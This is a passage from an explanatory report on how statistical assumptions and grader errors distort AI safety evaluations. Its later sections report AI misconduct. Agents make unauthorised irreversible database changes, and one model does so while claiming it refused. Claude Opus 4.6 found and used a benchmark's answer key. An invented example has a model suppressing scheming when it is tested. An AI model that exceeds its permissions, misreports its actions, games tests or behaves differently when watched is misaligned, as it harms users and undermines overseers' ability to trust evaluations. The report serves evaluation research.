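With ρ at 0.1, a + b is 9. If the failure rate q is 0.43%, a is 0.038, and a template has a 97.05% chance of passing all ten variants. The chance that all 100 templates pass is 0.9705^100, or 5%, so the 95% upper bound on q is 0.43%. This is higher than the binomial formula's 0.30% but lower than the heuristic's 0.57%.

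### From Miller's standard errors to measured correlations

Social scientists have corrected for clusters for decades, but evaluators of language models mostly ignored them until Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought in clustered standard errors. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from an unseen larger population. If s is a question's score and s̄ the average, the formula is

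SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. Pairs that tend to succeed or fail together make it larger. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. That threefold gap means a design effect of about 9. On MGSM, which has the same maths questions in many languages, the error was 1.9 times as large, and on the reading test RACE-H only 1.1 times.

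Several researchers have built on this correction. Chandrahas (2026) packages it as free software, *evalci*, which resamples whole clusters. Mandujano Reyes extends it to many models at once with a mixed-effects model, but this assumes the same correlation in every cluster, which Miller's formula doesn't require. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the correlation to measure how consistently an AI agent performs when it repeats a task.

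Measured correlations can be very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule averaged 0.90. The design effect is therefore about 40, and the benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Adjusting for this widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, and the three leading models were no longer distinguishable.

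As the same question is repeated more times, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeats. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when language models judged the same item ten times, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

The unit of counting matters too. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. Treating the prompts as independent gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

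Miller's formula doesn't help with a clean test because every score equals the average, which makes every term in the sum zero, and therefore the clustered standard error too. Resampling clusters has the same problem, since every resample is also clean. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave intervals with the wrong coverage on small samples. They propose a Bayesian model that, like the beta-binomial, gives each cluster its own rate.

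A simpler remedy is to count only one result per cluster. In simulations, *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) found that a 95% bound based on one answer per problem kept 95% coverage at every true error rate from 0.55% to 5%. When the bound counted every answer, its coverage fell below 95% as answers to the same problem became more correlated.

### A bad subgroup inside a good average

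Correcting for clusters makes a claim about the average failure rate more reliable, but an accurate average can still hide a group with a dangerously high failure rate. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) calculates how easily this happens in an audit for regulators. To establish that a system fails less than 5% of the time, the auditor tests 400 cases and passes the system if at most 11 fail. This limit keeps the chance of passing a system with a true failure rate of 5% or more to at most 2.5%.

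Suppose that a subgroup with 1% of the cases fails 15% of the time, three times the limit, and everyone else 2%. The average is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 15% = 2.13%

and the system passes with probability 0.849. This is a computed example with invented rates, not a measurement of any real system, and deVadoss says so.

The audit correctly shows that the average failure rate is below 5%. A larger audit of the same kind only makes a pass more likely, with a probability of 1.000 to three decimals at 1,600 cases. Of 400 random cases, about four come from the subgroup, and there is a 55% chance that the audit contains no subgroup failures.

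| Subgroup's share of cases | Average failure rate | Chance of passing, 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.13% | 0.849 |
| 5% | 2.65% | 0.628 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 0.330 |
| 20% | 4.60% | 0.042 |

An aggregate test is less likely to reveal failures in a smaller subgroup. deVadoss says that the audit gives no evidence about the small subgroup. For a 1% group that is almost literally true, because the average would be only 2.98% even if the group failed every time. A separate guarantee for the subgroup requires testing enough cases from it.

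Even if the company's 1,000 clean prompts were independent, the 0.30% bound on the average failure rate would still allow a 1% subgroup that fails 30% of the time.

### Agents that cause damage on some runs

Concentrated failures would be easy to find if the affected tasks failed every time, because a single run of each task would reveal them. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested this with 2,128 runs of nine models on simulated customer-service and IT work. Each model attempted 20 tasks, usually 8 or 16 times each. Khurdi compared the full database before and after each run, rather than asking a language model to grade it, and counted any irreversible change outside the task's scope as damage.

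One task asked the agent to advance a change that needed approval from an advisory board, with no approval on record. Models from all six families caused damage on it at least once. Khurdi had set aside three models for confirmation before running them, and later added two Claude models as an exploratory check. The damage came from these combinations:

| Model | Task | Runs with damage | Chance that one run misses it |
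|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Relinking service agreements | 12 of 16 | 25% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Reassigning cases | 10 of 16 | 38% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Change without approval | 4 of 16 | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Change without approval | 12 of 32 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Change without approval | 4 of 32 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (exploratory) | Change without approval | 5 of 32 | 84% |
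| Claude Haiku 4.5 (exploratory) | Change without approval | 1 of 16 | 94% |

The first three models caused damage 42 times, in 5 of their 60 combinations of model and task, and no combination failed every time. So the failures were concentrated in a few combinations but random within them. A single run of one of these five combinations would miss the damage 57.5% of the time on average. Among the four models Khurdi had used to develop the test, the average was 80% over 13 combinations. For Opus 4.6, an auditor would need 18 runs of the task where it caused damage to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%.

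Khurdi acknowledges that this proves little. The confirmation set had fewer than the eight damaging combinations the plan required, so the 57.5% is descriptive only. The title's claim also rests on a small sample. None of the five damaging combinations always failed, but by the zero-failure bound, up to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, of such combinations could still always fail. The tasks were built to provoke damage some of the time, so they don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

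More capable models caused damage on fewer tasks, from 7 of 20 for the smallest to 1 of 20 for the strongest, but the remaining damage was still random. One-shot audits are therefore more likely to miss it, because there are fewer bad tasks to find and each is no more likely to be caught. For most of the other combinations, the clean record comes from eight runs, which is compatible with a damage rate of up to 31%.

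Some of the damage was also hard to see. On the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B caused damage in 12 of 16 runs while saying it had refused, so anyone reading only its replies would have recorded safe refusals. The three confirmation models caused damage on that task in 20 runs, and the simulation's success checks passed 18 of them because they tested only whether the incident had been reopened and the change advanced.

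### Varying the correlation

The correlation is an obvious candidate for sensitivity analysis. An evaluator can't estimate it from a clean test, because there is no variation to divide between and within families, so they have to try a range of values. For the company's 1,000 clean prompts from 100 templates, the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate depends heavily on the value chosen.

| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Bound if rates follow a beta distribution | Bound if some templates never fail and the rest share one rate |
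|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.43% | 0.46% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.02% | 1.50% |
| 0.9 | 110 | 2.29% | 2.66% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

This exposes an evaluator who has counted 100 templates as 1,000 pieces of evidence. Under the beta distribution, the bound stays below the company's 2% limit until the correlation reaches about 0.84. Published values help to judge whether a correlation that high is plausible. Khurdi's runs gave 0.21 across the confirmation and exploratory models. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that handle email, calendars and documents, found 0.48 among repeated runs of a task, and the maintenance questions in *DiagnosticIQ* reached 0.9. None of these values comes from the company's assistant, and some describe scores rather than harmful failures, so they are only a guide to the range.

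The last two columns have the same average and the same correlation but different bounds. If the templates split into two groups, the limit stops holding at a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.84. The correlation describes pairs of outcomes, while a clean record depends on all of them. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives a more extreme example, with an average rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1. If one randomly chosen task is run 100 times, the chance of a clean record is about 10% when the rates follow a beta distribution and 47% when some tasks never fail. An evaluator who varies only the correlation will miss this difference, but can easily vary the distribution too.

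Varying the correlation can't reveal deVadoss's subgroup, because the average in that example is right and the correlation only changes how precisely the audit measures it. It also can't account for context C or show whether the prompts resemble real traffic. The calculation assumes that the evaluator has grouped the prompts into the right families. If the failures follow something the evaluator didn't record, such as a phrase that appears in several templates, then the templates aren't independent and even the bottom row of the table is too optimistic.

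Testing can also miss very rare failures. Suppose the tasks that never fail, 47% of the total in the last example, in fact fail once in 100,000 runs. Over 100 runs of a task, this changes the probability of any set of results by less than 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to detect from the data. If customers ran one of those tasks a million times, the company should expect about ten failures.

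## Graders whose error rates differ between groups

The calculations so far have mostly treated every recorded failure as a real one. But in a test with thousands of responses, the grader is often a language model, which misses some failures and flags some good responses. An evaluator can correct a failure rate for these errors, but the usual correction makes another homogeneity assumption, that the grader's error rates are the same in every group.

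### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of good responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the grader correctly flags a fraction Se of the failures and wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of the good responses, so the share p that it flags is

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives

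θ = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders. To estimate Se and Sp, the evaluator has people label a calibration set, a smaller collection of responses that the model has also graded.

Suppose the grader flags 5% of responses as failures, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true failure rate is then 0.03 ÷ 0.78 = 3.8%. The raw 5% is too high because false alarms (1.9% of all responses) outnumber missed failures (0.8%).

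The correction breaks down when the grader flags nothing, because the numerator is then zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated grader for a company's live transaction agents that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. That grader caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If the company's 1,000 clean prompts had gone through a grader that catches one failure in five and never raises a false alarm, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.5% instead of 0.30%.

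### The same flags in two contexts

Now suppose the grader catches 80% of failures in context A but only 40% in context B, perhaps because B's failures take expertise to notice. Its specificity is 0.98 in both contexts, and it flags 5% of responses in each. The true failure rate in A is still 3.8%, but in B it is 0.03 ÷ 0.38 = 7.9%.

A pooled correction hides the difference between A and B. If 80% of the responses come from A and 20% from B, the true overall rate is 4.7%, and the grader catches 66% of all failures. A large random calibration set would give that 66%, and the formula would give the correct overall rate. But it would also give 4.7% for A and B separately, because they have the same flagged rate. If the calibration set came only from A, the formula would give an overall rate of 3.8% instead of 4.7%.

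Estimating sensitivity separately in each context requires human-labelled failures from each. In this example, 200 random human labels would include only about three failures from B. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety study, had people label 185 responses from 36 combinations of model and test configuration, five or six from each. Two model graders agreed with the human labels on whether a response was unsafe in 178 and 177 cases. The agreement statistics imply that only 15 of the 185 responses were unsafe, so at least 21 of the 36 combinations had no unsafe responses.

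Even evaluators who correct for grader error usually assume that a single pair of error rates applies to every item. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a grader's sensitivity and specificity from 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The paper lists the constant error rates as a limitation. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their authorised limits, reports the raw violation rate and, as a sensitivity analysis, the corrected one. Comparing the two shows how much the grader's average errors matter, but neither would reveal a difference in the grader's error rates between groups of tasks.

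### Evidence that grader errors vary

Graders' errors often vary with the subject matter. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a model grader with human labels and found 329 errors. Violence accounted for 118 of the 233 false alarms, and sexual content accounted for 34 of the 76 missed failures. These are counts, so part of the difference may come from how many responses fell in each category.

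Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had language models label online news comments that people had already rated for toxicity. Among comments that the human raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater's false alarm rate rose only from 6% to 10% between the same two groups. Replies deep in a discussion address someone more often, so under Haiku's labels toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. Under the human labels, it fell by 0.12 points. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" in a sample of the comments, two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

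The Rogan–Gladen correction made the false trend steeper. When every group is assigned the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), the correction divides the difference between two groups' flagged rates by Se + Sp − 1. Haiku caught about 65% of toxic comments and passed about 81% of the others, so the divisor was about 0.46, and the rise grew to 2.02 points per level.

A grader can agree closely with people overall and still misstate the differences between groups. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. Yue and Vance prove that a grader with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, even if it flagged as many comments as the human raters did.

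Grader errors can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. For the grader, Mistral Large, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than random grading. The raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded the true difference.

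On mathematics questions, the grader's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, yet applying the same correction to both still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically tied. The non-significant difference was again weak evidence that the grader's quality was equal for both models.

### Swapping the grader

An obvious sensitivity analysis is to grade the same responses with a different model, but this can expose an error only if the second grader doesn't share it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven automated safety graders on Chinese-language responses and found that all seven became much worse at catching unsafe answers to one kind of disguised request, so replacing any of them with another would not have revealed the problem.

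Adding graders has the same limit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had several copies of a model vote on each answer. Predictions that treated the copies' errors as independent were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points. Allowing for correlated errors reduced the typical gap to less than one point.

Swapping graders is informative when the graders do differ, as in *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026). The ASSERT tool builds an audit from a written specification of what to measure and how. One language model helps draft the scoring rules and test cases, another plays the user in conversations with the audited system, and a judge model scores the transcripts. The result is the share of conversations that comply with the rules.

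In their main audit, which covered deception, Fogliato and colleagues paired each of six forbidden behaviours, such as inventing evidence, with each of four situations, such as a user starting from a false premise. Five scenarios for each pair gave 120 conversations of up to six turns. The judge scored each conversation on ten criteria, and a conversation complied only if it met every criterion that applied.

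When GPT-5.5 was both the audited system and the judge, it rated 82% of conversations compliant. Regrading the same transcripts five times gave 81–83%, and grading three new sets of conversations gave 82–87%. Using a different judge changed the rate much more. On identical transcripts, Claude Opus 4.7 rated 80% compliant and Grok 4.3 rated 95% compliant, so the apparent deception rate was either 20% or 5%. The rates from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differed by two points, but both judges flagged only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

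Fogliato and colleagues then had all three judges grade all three systems. The figures are the percentages of conversations that complied:

| Judge | Auditing GPT-5.5 | Auditing Opus 4.7 | Auditing Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

This table provides a test of constant grader error that needs no human labels. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, and does better than chance, the share it flags rises with the true rate. All such judges would therefore rank the systems in the same order, apart from sampling noise. But GPT-5.5 put itself 18 points ahead of Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 put itself 17 points ahead of GPT-5.5. With 120 conversations per system, gaps that large are very unlikely to be chance. So if all the judges are measuring the same thing, at least one must err at different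 rates on different systems, but the table can't show which judge is right.

This matters for benchmarks that rely on graders' errors cancelling out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how systems respond to attempts to get around their safety training, uses a grader that passes 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, so a perfectly safe system would appear to fail about 38% of the time. The benchmark's designers warn against treating the measured failure rates as precise. They grade systems against a fixed reference, which largely removes errors common to all systems. Errors that differ between systems, like those of the ASSERT judges, would remain.

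### Stable totals and uneven criteria

Fogliato and colleagues repeated the analysis for three other concepts: how systems represent disability, how they respond to people in crisis, and whether they infer sensitive attributes such as a user's health or religion. For crisis response, the way of provoking the behaviour mattered most, and the worst case and a natural mixture differed by more than 30 points. For sensitive attributes, no change of judge, scoring rule or way of provoking the behaviour moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points. Yet rates for individual criteria ranged from 0%, for a control criterion, to 50%, for directly attributing a characteristic to someone.

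The 6 points are how far the total moves when the evaluator changes one choice, while the 0–50% range is how much the criteria differ under the same choices. If half the conversations test a behaviour with a rate of 0% and half test one with a rate of 50%, the total is 25%. A new judge who raises the 50% to 56% moves the total by only 3 points. The stable total shows that these choices have little effect on the average, but it does not show whether the criteria have similar rates.

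The scoring rule itself can make specificity unequal. Suppose a conversation fails if the judge flags any criterion, and the judge wrongly flags each criterion 2% of the time, independently of the others. A good conversation with k applicable criteria then fails with probability 1 − 0.98^k, which is 10% for five criteria and 18% for ten. Conversations with more applicable criteria will look worse even if the system behaves equally well in all of them.

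### Corrections that need a random sample of human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator grades every response with the model, has people label a random sample, and calculates

estimate = flagged rate on all responses − average of (grader's label − human label) in the sample

where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Suppose the grader flags 5.0% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 500, it flags 26 and people find 24 failures, so it overcounts by 0.4 points and the estimate is 4.6%. The grader may err differently in A and B, because a random sample includes both kinds of error in the right proportions on average.

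PPI's advantage over using the human labels alone depends on the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for PPI's variance. By that formula, the standard error for the grader in the two-context example would be 0.86 points, against 0.94 for the 500 human labels alone. The variant PPI++ gives the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative. Chen and colleagues prove that for large samples even ordinary PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that if evaluators had already used the automatic scores to spread the human labels across similar responses, also using the scores to adjust the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only 1–5%.

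Each method can work where the other fails. Lee and colleagues point out that the share of failures in a calibration set can differ from the share in real use, because people build such sets to study the grader's mistakes. If half of the set is failures, a grader with the original sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.98 flags 41% of it, which is 9 percentage points too low. Adding those 9 points to a flagged rate of 5% in real use gives 14%, when the true rate is 3.8%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 3.8%, provided the grader's error rates are the same in the calibration set and in real use.

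| Method | What it assumes about the human-labelled responses |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | The grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on them as on the test |
| PPI and PPI++ | They are a random sample of the responses under evaluation |
| Stratified maximum likelihood | They are a random sample within each stratum, and the grader's error rates are constant there |

The last method, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates jointly within each stratum, using human labels to restrict the error rates to a plausible range. This adds some bias but reduces noise. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, mostly when labels were scarce. However, the strata were levels of the grader's confidence, so a grader that is confidently wrong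 about medical questions could still distort the estimate.

A random sample must also come from the right model. Most versions of PPI assume that earlier results don't influence which responses people label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which develops a version for rankings that relaxes this assumption. Proper sampling doesn't make every interval reliable. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. In Yue and Vance's simulated audits, PPI++'s 95% intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time in the worst case, because a small uniform sample rarely included the few comments that mattered most.

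### Human raters who disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, and Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. When failures are rare, even a low human error rate matters. Suppose 1% of responses are failures, and a rater catches all of them but wrongly marks 2% of the good responses as failures. The rater will report a failure rate of 3.0%, and PPI will give the same figure on average, because it estimates the rate that the raters would report. A majority vote of three such raters would give 1.1% if their mistakes were independent.

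Voting doesn't settle disagreements about what counts as a failure. In Yue and Vance's data, the original raters saw each reply alone and called 7.2% of one set of replies toxic. Other raters, who also saw the comment being answered, called 1.2% of the same replies toxic. An evaluator has to decide which rate the grader should reproduce.

A grader's apparent error rate can also depend on which raters it is compared with. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual raters on three datasets. On one, the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with raters from other ethnic groups 23–30% of the time. Disagreement rates did not differ between groups on the other two, so the gap may be specific to that dataset or partly due to chance.

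Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated ways of dividing a rating budget, using datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and similar subjective judgments. Reproducible results often required more than ten raters per item, compared with the usual one to five. Adding items helped most for matching the majority vote, while adding raters helped most for capturing the range of opinion. With a good split between items and raters, about 1,000 ratings could be enough. But if the company gave ten raters to each response, 1,000 ratings would cover only 100 responses. At a 5% failure rate, those would include about five failures across all contexts, from which the company would have to estimate the grader's sensitivity in each one.

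## Whether test results carry over to deployment

Even if every answer is graded correctly, a test only measures how often a system fails in the test. Predicting how often it will fail in use requires an assumption about how the two rates are related, and most people assume, without saying so, that they are equal. The rates can differ, for example, because users word their requests differently from test writers, because users may ignore a good answer, or because the model may behave differently when it has signs that someone is testing it.

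### A medical trial with the same cases in both settings

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared the same models on the same cases with and without users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups talked to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

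When Bean and colleagues gave the medical scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5% and 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often as those with one, and they were better at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which corresponds to success rates of roughly 47% and 34%.

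Both settings used the same ten scenarios, so a different mix of cases can't explain the drop. In the transcripts, correct answers were lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because people left out details. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Second, people had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking suggestions at random.

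Two kinds of test without human participants would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but the scenarios they found hard were unrelated to the ones real people found hard. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

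The trial also differs from real use, since participants read about an illness they didn't have and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

### Splitting the gap into steps

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to investigate what caused the drop from 95% to 34%. They started from the benchmark and made it more realistic one step at a time.

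| What the evaluation includes | Success rate | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's full description in one prompt | 95% | |
| A patient's own wording in one prompt | 83% | 12 points |
| A patient's own wording over several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| The person's final answer | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind the first two drops task assumptions. They concern the conversation itself, so an evaluator can check them by comparing some real conversations with the test. The last drop comes from an outcome assumption, that the person will act on what the model tells them. Conversations can't test that, because a transcript in which the model names the right condition looks the same whether the person then writes it down or ignores it. Even a benchmark made entirely of real conversations would therefore have given a result of about 64%.

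The size of each drop depends on the order in which the evaluator relaxes the assumptions. Raman and colleagues write the gap as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption, but warn that the sum is approximate because relaxing one assumption can change the effect of relaxing another. They note that wording and number of turns would account for different shares if the evaluator relaxed those two assumptions in the other order, but would still account for 31 points together.

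Moving the last step changes the breakdown more. Of every 95 correct answers, 64 remained after the conversation, and people then kept 34 of those 64, or 53%. If people would also have kept 53% of the correct answers when the models worked from the doctors' full descriptions, taking that step first would lower the success rate from 95% to about 50%, a drop of 45 points, and leave only 16 points for the conversation. The same data would then make the user's decision seem almost three times as important as the conversation, instead of equally important.

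The figure of 64% is also uncertain. Bean and colleagues count that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations on average, which would split the gap into 26 and 35 points. Raman and colleagues intend their numbers as a rough guide to which assumptions matter most and say the numbers may not apply elsewhere. They also acknowledge that task and outcome assumptions are ends of a spectrum, and that some assumptions cannot be tested even with outcome data.

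Unlike a recalculation of the benchmark results alone, this sensitivity analysis did reveal the problem, because the trial had supplied data for every step.

Other studies show that good test results may not lead to good outcomes, depending on how people use the output. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers liked notes written with a language model's help but were no better at deciding which patients to test. Mukundan and colleagues cite a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, who did better at practice problems when they had GPT-4 but did worse than the control group once they lost access to it.

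Mukundan and colleagues point out that a randomised trial supports a claim about the particular combination of model, people and workflow that it tested. Applying that claim to another population requires assumptions about which differences matter, so the 34% in the medical trial may not be the rate for real patients.

### How benchmark prompts differ from real ones

In the medical trial, scores fell 12 points when the wording changed from doctors' to patients'. For safety tests, Kaur measured how much the wording differs from that of real users, but not how much the difference affects results. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests that evaluators use to check that a model refuses, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

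One comparison measured similarity by the words that texts share, giving more weight to rare words. The other used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second, more than three times the average similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

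This is good evidence against using a failure rate from these benchmarks as the failure rate in ordinary conversation. But LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, while the benchmarks are supposed to resemble requests from people trying to misuse a model. Kaur stresses that a benchmark could be far from everyday traffic and still close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this at scale, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

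Good results on both AdvBench and HarmBench don't settle whether results carry over to deployment either. On two other measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. None of these distances measures how much failure rates differ. A model can fail equally often on two very different sets of texts, and adding irrelevant text can change its accuracy on particular questions by tens of percentage points. Turning a distance between texts into a numerical limit on the failure rate requires further assumptions.

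### The Evaluation Differential

A model might also behave differently on the same task depending on whether the setting looks like a test. The setting includes the system prompt, the tools the model can use and formatting typical of benchmarks. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the difference as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often the model shows a behaviour in test-like settings and P_D is how often it does so on the same tasks in settings that resemble deployment. Each behaviour has its own ED, so a model could have a large one for deception and none for coding ability. The grader also has to score the same response identically in both settings.

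Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an averaged score cannot identify ED. Suppose half of an evaluation's runs take place in test-like settings and half in deployment-like ones, and the evaluator reports only the overall rate. Model 1 always shows the behaviour in test-like settings and never in the others. Model 2 shows it half the time everywhere. Their scores are

Model 1: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Model 2: ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

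The scores are equal, yet ED is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

This is the same problem as losing the column that shows which context each prompt came from, and recording the setting of each run solves it. Most evaluations include no deployment-like runs, which is the harder problem of context C in the company's example. For some tasks, such as a competitive benchmark or a staged attack, it may be impossible to build a realistic deployment version. In those cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues classify the claim about deployment as undetermined.

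They also give an invented example of how much this can matter. A model schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues its own aims, in 5% of tests, and the developer's limit for deployment is 10%. Suppose ED is −20 points because the model suppresses the behaviour when it seems to be in a test. The deployment rate is then

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

which is two and a half times the limit. A much smaller difference would be enough to break the limit, since any ED below −5 points puts the deployment rate above 10%.

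A model can behave differently in deployment than in testing without recognising that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model's score on the institute's sycophancy scale differed by 24 points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question.

### Models that recognise tests

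Evidence is nevertheless growing that models recognise tests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed that the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, looked like benchmark questions. The model guessed which benchmark it was, found the answer key and used it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues quote figures on how often this happens from two Anthropic documents. One describes natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text, and the other is the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

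| Sign of recognition | Where | How often | Anthropic's document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | about 26% of problems | Natural language autoencoders |
| Internal activity | A test of destructive actions in coding | 16% | Natural language autoencoders |
| Internal activity | Real conversations on claude.ai, from users who had opted in | under 1% | Natural language autoencoders |
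| The model's own words | One alignment evaluation | about 9% of transcripts | Claude Opus 4.7 system card |

The contrast between 26% and under 1% suggests that the model represents tests differently from real use. It doesn't establish that the model behaves differently because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, nobody measured behaviour in matched deployment-like settings. The 26% and the 9% come from different evaluations, so comparing them doesn't show how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

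*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for six models, using a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one real user prompt and one evaluation prompt, the classifier correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time for every model. But the real prompts came from one dataset and the evaluation prompts from others. Prompts from different datasets also differ in style and subject, so the classifier may partly be detecting those differences.

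Developers often judge whether models know they are being tested by looking at what the models write, because it is the easiest sign to check. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models rarely mentioned being tested, but cautions that they are probably sometimes aware of it without writing so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a better comparison, between how often the model mentions tests in its safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The two rates were similar for Beam, except on the jailbreak evaluation. This comparison can expose an unrealistic test, but the report warns that a model's silence isn't evidence that it is unaware.

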